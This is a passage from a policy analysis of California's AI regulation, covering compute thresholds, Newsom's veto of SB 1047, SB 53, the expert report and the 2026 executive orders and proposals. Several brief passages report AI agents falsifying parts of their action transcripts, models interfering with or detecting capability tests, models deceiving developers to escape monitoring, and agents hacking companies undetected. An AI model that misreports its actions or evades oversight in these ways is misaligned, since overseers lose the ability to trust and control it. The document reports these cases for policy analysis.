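Even if training costs fell slowly, a fixed threshold could eventually exempt models as capable as those it once covered. Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model that took 3 × 10^26 operations and $225 million to train, and that the computation and money needed to match it halve every year. After two years, a developer could match it with 7.5 × 10^25 operations and about $56 million. SB 1047 would have covered the original model but not the equally capable later one, which the fixed $100 million minimum would have kept exempt even after 2027.

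Compute thresholds still have advantages. A developer knows roughly how much computation it plans to use before training begins, when there is no model to test. The journalist Kelsey Piper, also quoted on thezvi, defended special treatment for the most expensive models because it keeps barriers low for startups. If dangerous abilities usually appear first in the largest models, testing those models gives everyone else some warning before cheaper models develop the same abilities.

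The better response to aging compute thresholds is to measure capability directly. OpenAI's internal rules already do this to some extent. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI’s Upcoming Astra Model Raises Autonomous Cyberattack Concerns* reports that in August 2026, before releasing Astra, OpenAI suspended some internal development because the model might reach the company's "critical" level for hacking ability. The suspension was based on what the model could do, not on how much compute had gone into it or which customers would use it. A law could use compute to decide who must test their models, and the test results to decide what precautions they must take. It could also require tests of models trained with less compute when there is a specific reason to worry about them.

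Models can interfere with capability tests, and a law that relies on these tests has to allow for that. Wijk and colleagues examined transcripts of agents' actions in the July incident and found that the agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of them.

Falling costs do not by themselves favor regulating AI by its use, because as an ability gets cheaper, more people can obtain it, including those who will ignore any limits. In November 2026, the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks, helped by cheap open models and illegal resale of access to other models. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, adds that attackers were using software designed for defensive testing, so its intended purpose did not prevent misuse. The agency also said that the attacks exploited no new weaknesses, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis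 on marginal risk and ordinary defenses.

Cheap models also make model-level rules harder to enforce. Regulators will have more developers to supervise, many of them outside California, and no state can withdraw weights that are already public. Patching and similar defenses may then matter more than any rule about AI. But rules for high-risk deployments would not solve this problem, because attackers can use AI against a water company that has never deployed it.

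## What did Newsom and California do after the veto?

Newsom kept making decisions about AI for two years after he vetoed SB 1047. If he rejected the bill because it ignored high-risk environments, the rules for frontier models that he later supported should depend on where people use the models. If he mainly objected that it left out small models, the later rules should cover small models.

### Did anyone believe him?

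Kelsey Piper did not believe that Newsom vetoed SB 1047 for not being comprehensive enough. On thezvi, Mowshowitz quotes her asking whether a single person in California did. She thought that lobbyists had pressed him into the veto and that he would have vetoed a broader bill too. Mowshowitz agreed that a lower size threshold would have made Newsom less likely to sign. He suggested worry about the effect on industry, successful lobbying and presidential ambition as other motives. He also pointed out that Newsom had warned of the bill's "chilling effect" only weeks earlier, which Mowshowitz took as concern for small developers, yet the veto message faulted the bill for leaving small models alone. Michael Cohen, another critic of the veto, said Newsom could have told Wiener's office at any time that the bill didn't go far enough.

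Mowshowitz found only one person who took even some of the message as genuine: Dean Ball, who had opposed SB 1047.

Neither Piper nor Mowshowitz had direct evidence of Newsom's motives, and most of their doubts concerned his complaint about small models. But Mowshowitz thought the complaint about high-risk environments was wrong rather than nonsense, and he expected Newsom to act on it by regulating particular uses of AI.

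### What Newsom's experts said about thresholds

The expert group that Newsom announced alongside the veto published its final report in June 2025. Fei-Fei Li led the group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) takes no position on any particular bill. It focuses on frontier models because the group understood the governor's request that way. Some readers of the March draft urged the group to recommend rules for particular uses or deployment settings, but the final report lists these suggestions among the topics outside its scope.

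The report does discuss use in its chapter on thresholds, where it describes four kinds:

- properties of the developer, such as its number of employees;
- the cost of building the model, including the computation used to train it;
- properties of the model, such as its score on a test of hacking ability;
- the model's impact, which depends on how many people use it and for what, with hiring, housing, health and criminal justice among the examples.

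Bommasani and colleagues recommend choosing a threshold that matches the purpose of the rule. A law against the misuse of dangerous capabilities might use test results, while a law against large-scale harm from the adoption of AI might use impact. They say legislators should not use training computation alone, partly because it ignores how companies distribute a model and how people adopt it. At most, training computation might serve as an easy first filter to find developers that deserve closer attention.

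This supports part of Newsom's case. His experts agreed that computation is a poor stand-in for danger and that the type of use can matter. But they also identified a practical problem with relying on use: a developer learns a model's real impact only after release. A law that identifies dangerous models by their customers can hardly regulate how developers train them. Developers of open-weight models may never learn who uses them.

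The report also found that the case for worrying about frontier models had grown stronger since the veto. One OpenAI model had outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on a test, and Anthropic had added safeguards to a new model because it could not rule out that the model would help people make weapons. Some models could often detect when they were being tested. The report still called the evidence on biological attacks and loss of control incomplete, and recommended public disclosure, outside evaluation, whistleblower protection and incident reporting as policies that would produce more evidence.

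### SB 53

Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Wiener wrote both bills. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. SB 1047 used the same threshold but also set a minimum training cost, which SB 53 omits.

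The law has two tiers. Every company that trains a frontier model is a "frontier developer" and must publish a short report when it releases a new model. The report includes the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them. The company must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. If an incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the company must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

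A "large frontier developer" had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, counting its affiliates. It has several further duties:

- It must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework has to explain how the company tests for catastrophic risk, decides whether its safeguards are adequate, protects unreleased models from theft and uses outside evaluators.
- When it releases a model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outsiders took part.
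- It must send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. The framework has to address this risk too, including the possibility that a model will get around human oversight.

"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes the control of its developer or user.

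SB 53 therefore kept the basic design of SB 1047. It regulates the developers of the largest models, requires the biggest of those developers to write and follow their own safety plans, covers internal use, and protects whistleblowers. But it dropped the most demanding parts. The state can't block a model's release on the grounds that it poses an unreasonable risk, and companies don't need an annual outside audit or the ability to shut down every copy they control. Penalties apply only to large frontier developers, and the maximum is $1 million per violation, compared with a maximum of at least $10 million for a first violation under SB 1047.

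Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 took no account of high-risk environments applies equally to SB 53, which he signed. None of SB 53's duties depends on whether a hospital or a furniture store uses the model. A developer has to disclose the model's intended uses, but its other duties are the same whatever uses it discloses.

SB 53 doesn't do much about small models either. It drops SB 1047's minimum training cost, so it covers a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations and $60 million to train, which SB 1047 would have missed. But it still excludes small specialized models, the gap Newsom had criticized in SB 1047. The California Legislature acknowledged in the law's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risks in the future, and that it might then need to pass more legislation.

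The threshold is harder to change than SB 1047's would have been, because the Department of Technology must review the definitions annually but can only recommend changes to the legislature. The revenue test also fits poorly with the advice of the experts, who had warned against generic tests of company size because small companies can build influential and risky models. Combining the test with a compute threshold does at least exclude large companies that only experiment with AI.

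Newsom's signing of SB 53 is strong evidence that he didn't require a bill to consider the setting in which AI is used. Signing it is consistent with the view that he found SB 1047 too burdensome, since SB 53 kept that bill's design but removed much of the burden. It is also consistent with his demand for evidence in the veto message, because the expert report came first and recommended much of what the law contains. The signing can't show which of these concerns mattered more to him.

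### Newsom's record on particular uses

Newsom did support some measures for particular settings. On the day of the veto, he signed SB 896, which requires the Office of Emergency Services to expand its work on threats that generative AI poses to critical infrastructure. The Governor of California (2024) said these included threats that could lead to mass casualties, and that the office was already working with frontier-model companies on energy infrastructure. The law covers places where AI could do great harm, such as power stations, but it assigns a state agency to study the danger and puts no new duty on companies that run AI there.

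In March 2026, Newsom issued an executive order on the AI that the state buys. The Governor of California's *As Trump rolls back protections, Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order* (2026) says the order aims to make companies seeking state contracts show that they have policies to prevent misuse and protect privacy. These requirements depend on who the customer is, so they don't apply to companies that never sell to the state.

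Newsom's decisions on employment were less consistent. In the fall of 2025, he vetoed SB 7, a bill on employers' use of automated systems to make decisions about workers. Firing someone is surely the kind of "critical decision-making" he had accused SB 1047 of ignoring. In his veto message, he objected that SB 7 would impose notice requirements on businesses using even harmless tools and restrict employers too broadly. This resembles his complaint that SB 1047 applied strict standards to basic functions, although SB 7 was a use-based bill. He may have wanted rules only for the most harmful uses, or he may have been reluctant to burden businesses with either kind of bill.

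According to CalMatters (2026), AFL-CIO president Liz Shuler and other labor leaders pledged in February 2026 not to support a Newsom presidential campaign in 2028 unless he protected workers from AI, citing the veto as one reason. In May, the state Senate passed a similar bill, the No Robo Bosses Act, which would stop businesses from firing or disciplining someone solely because of an automated decision. Two days later, Newsom issued an executive order on AI and work, which the head of the California Labor Federation called welcome but not enough. He signed worker-protection laws that September.

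Newsom was willing to sign rules on particular uses of AI, as he had been before the veto. But he handled them separately from rules for frontier models and didn't use them to replace SB 1047. Mowshowitz correctly expected more use-based rules, but he was wrong that Newsom would choose them instead of rules for models.

### Stronger rules for frontier models

In September 2026, Newsom signed two laws on independent AI assessment. SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organizations, which would assess the safety of AI models and systems. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity. Both laws cover assessments of models and of the systems built on them, so neither law is limited to one of the two approaches. For now, the laws mainly prepare a supply of qualified inspectors, whom other laws could require developers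 to hire.

On September 18, he went further. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gave state agencies until November 16 to advise on whether four changes to the law were feasible and likely to work:

- making large frontier developers host independent verifiers in their laboratories for periodic audits;
- having verifiers check the safety frameworks and risk assessments that companies already have to produce;
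- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, which verifiers would test on an ongoing basis;
- expanding the definition of a critical safety incident to include recent cases in which developers lost control of their models.

The last item addresses a weakness in SB 53 that the July break-in at Hugging Face exposed. Three of the law's four kinds of incident require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to elicit it and must show a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents falsified some of their records, so the fourth kind might apply, but a company could reasonably dispute that.

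Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, described the order as a "change of tune" and noted that the vetoed bill had contained some of the same measures. SB 1047 required outside audits and the ability to carry out a full shutdown, essentially a kill switch. Newsom now asked how to bring both back. All four items apply to developers or their models, regardless of who the customers are.

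The order itself set deadlines for carrying out the two new laws but imposed no new duties on developers. The Government Operations Agency must publish its criteria for verification organizations by May 1, 2027, and complete its first tasks on AI auditors by December 1, 2027.

### How Newsom explains the change

The order gives Newsom's reasons for acting. It cites apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI, and AI agents that defeated security measures and hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months. It also says that some industry leaders had asked for stricter regulation and that the federal government was not going to act. The order's summary of his record mentions the experts he convened in 2024 and the signing of SB 53, but not the veto of SB 1047. The order doesn't say whether he still thinks a law should take account of high-risk environments.

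New evidence is a reasonable explanation for the kill switch and the embedded verifiers. Newsom wrote in 2024 that regulation had to keep pace with the technology, and the incidents of summer 2026 were much more alarming than anything the public knew about when he vetoed SB 1047. But these incidents can't explain why he accepted a model-level law in 2025. The experts' report and SB 53's lighter requirements are better explanations for that decision.

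Politics could explain much of this too. Kuang attributes the order to growing public alarm, and Focal News' *Newsom Weighs Special Session on AI Safety* (2026) reports many expect Newsom to run for president in 2028. By the fall of 2026, the evidence and his political interests both favored stricter rules, so his recent conduct does little to show which of them motivated him.

### The November recommendations

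The agencies' answer, an 85-page report called *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on November 18. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarizes its main proposals. The agencies propose that the state, rather than the companies, set baseline safety standards for all AI developers. They also propose that companies undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and have verified plans for shutting down their models. In an emergency, the state would be able to order an immediate shutdown.

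The report also proposes a standby power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. AI Special Session's *Newsom*, a campaign page that calls for a cap now, quotes the report: "We do not recommend that the state impose a cap immediately."

In several ways, these proposals are stricter than the bill that Newsom vetoed:

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (law) | November 2026 proposals |
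|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | Developers above 10^26 operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Baseline standards for all AI developers |
| Who sets the safety rules | Mainly the developer | Mainly the developer | The state sets minimum standards |
| Outside checks | Annual audit | Developer discloses any outside role | Mandatory testing at every stage |
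| Shutdown | Developer must be able to do it | No requirement | Developer must be able to do it, and the state can order it |
| AI that designs its successors | No specific limit | No specific limit | State could impose a cap |

The proposal for baseline standards might address Newsom's earlier complaint about small models, depending on what the standards require and how legislators define an AI developer. The official summary doesn't address his complaint about high-risk environments, since it doesn't set different duties based on where customers use a model. Testing would begin during training, before there were any customers, and a cap on self-improvement would restrict what a developer does inside its own laboratory.

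Newsom has since moved away from the term "kill switch". At a Politico event on December 1, he said nobody could find such a switch and not everyone was convinced it existed. McCormick (2026), in *Gavin Newsom Wants an Emergency Brake on AI. Here's His Plan*, reports that he now prefers an "emergency brake" that can slow a system down. This may be more realistic than a single button, but a gradual brake may be less useful against a model that has already copied itself elsewhere.

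None of the November proposals is law. Newsom could call the legislature into a special session to consider them, but he had not done so by November 26, when he had less than six weeks left in office. "I would love to do it. But I need a partner," he said that week, according to Focal News. Legislative leaders had not publicly committed themselves.

At the Politico event, Newsom announced a more modest step. KQED's *Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws* (2026) reports that he planned to issue an executive order the following week so that agencies could start preparing for laws the legislature has yet to pass. He said four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the report and that he thought new laws could pass within a few months. His successor, Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, would then decide whether to sign them. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations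 Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, though this does not yet commit him to signing any particular bill.
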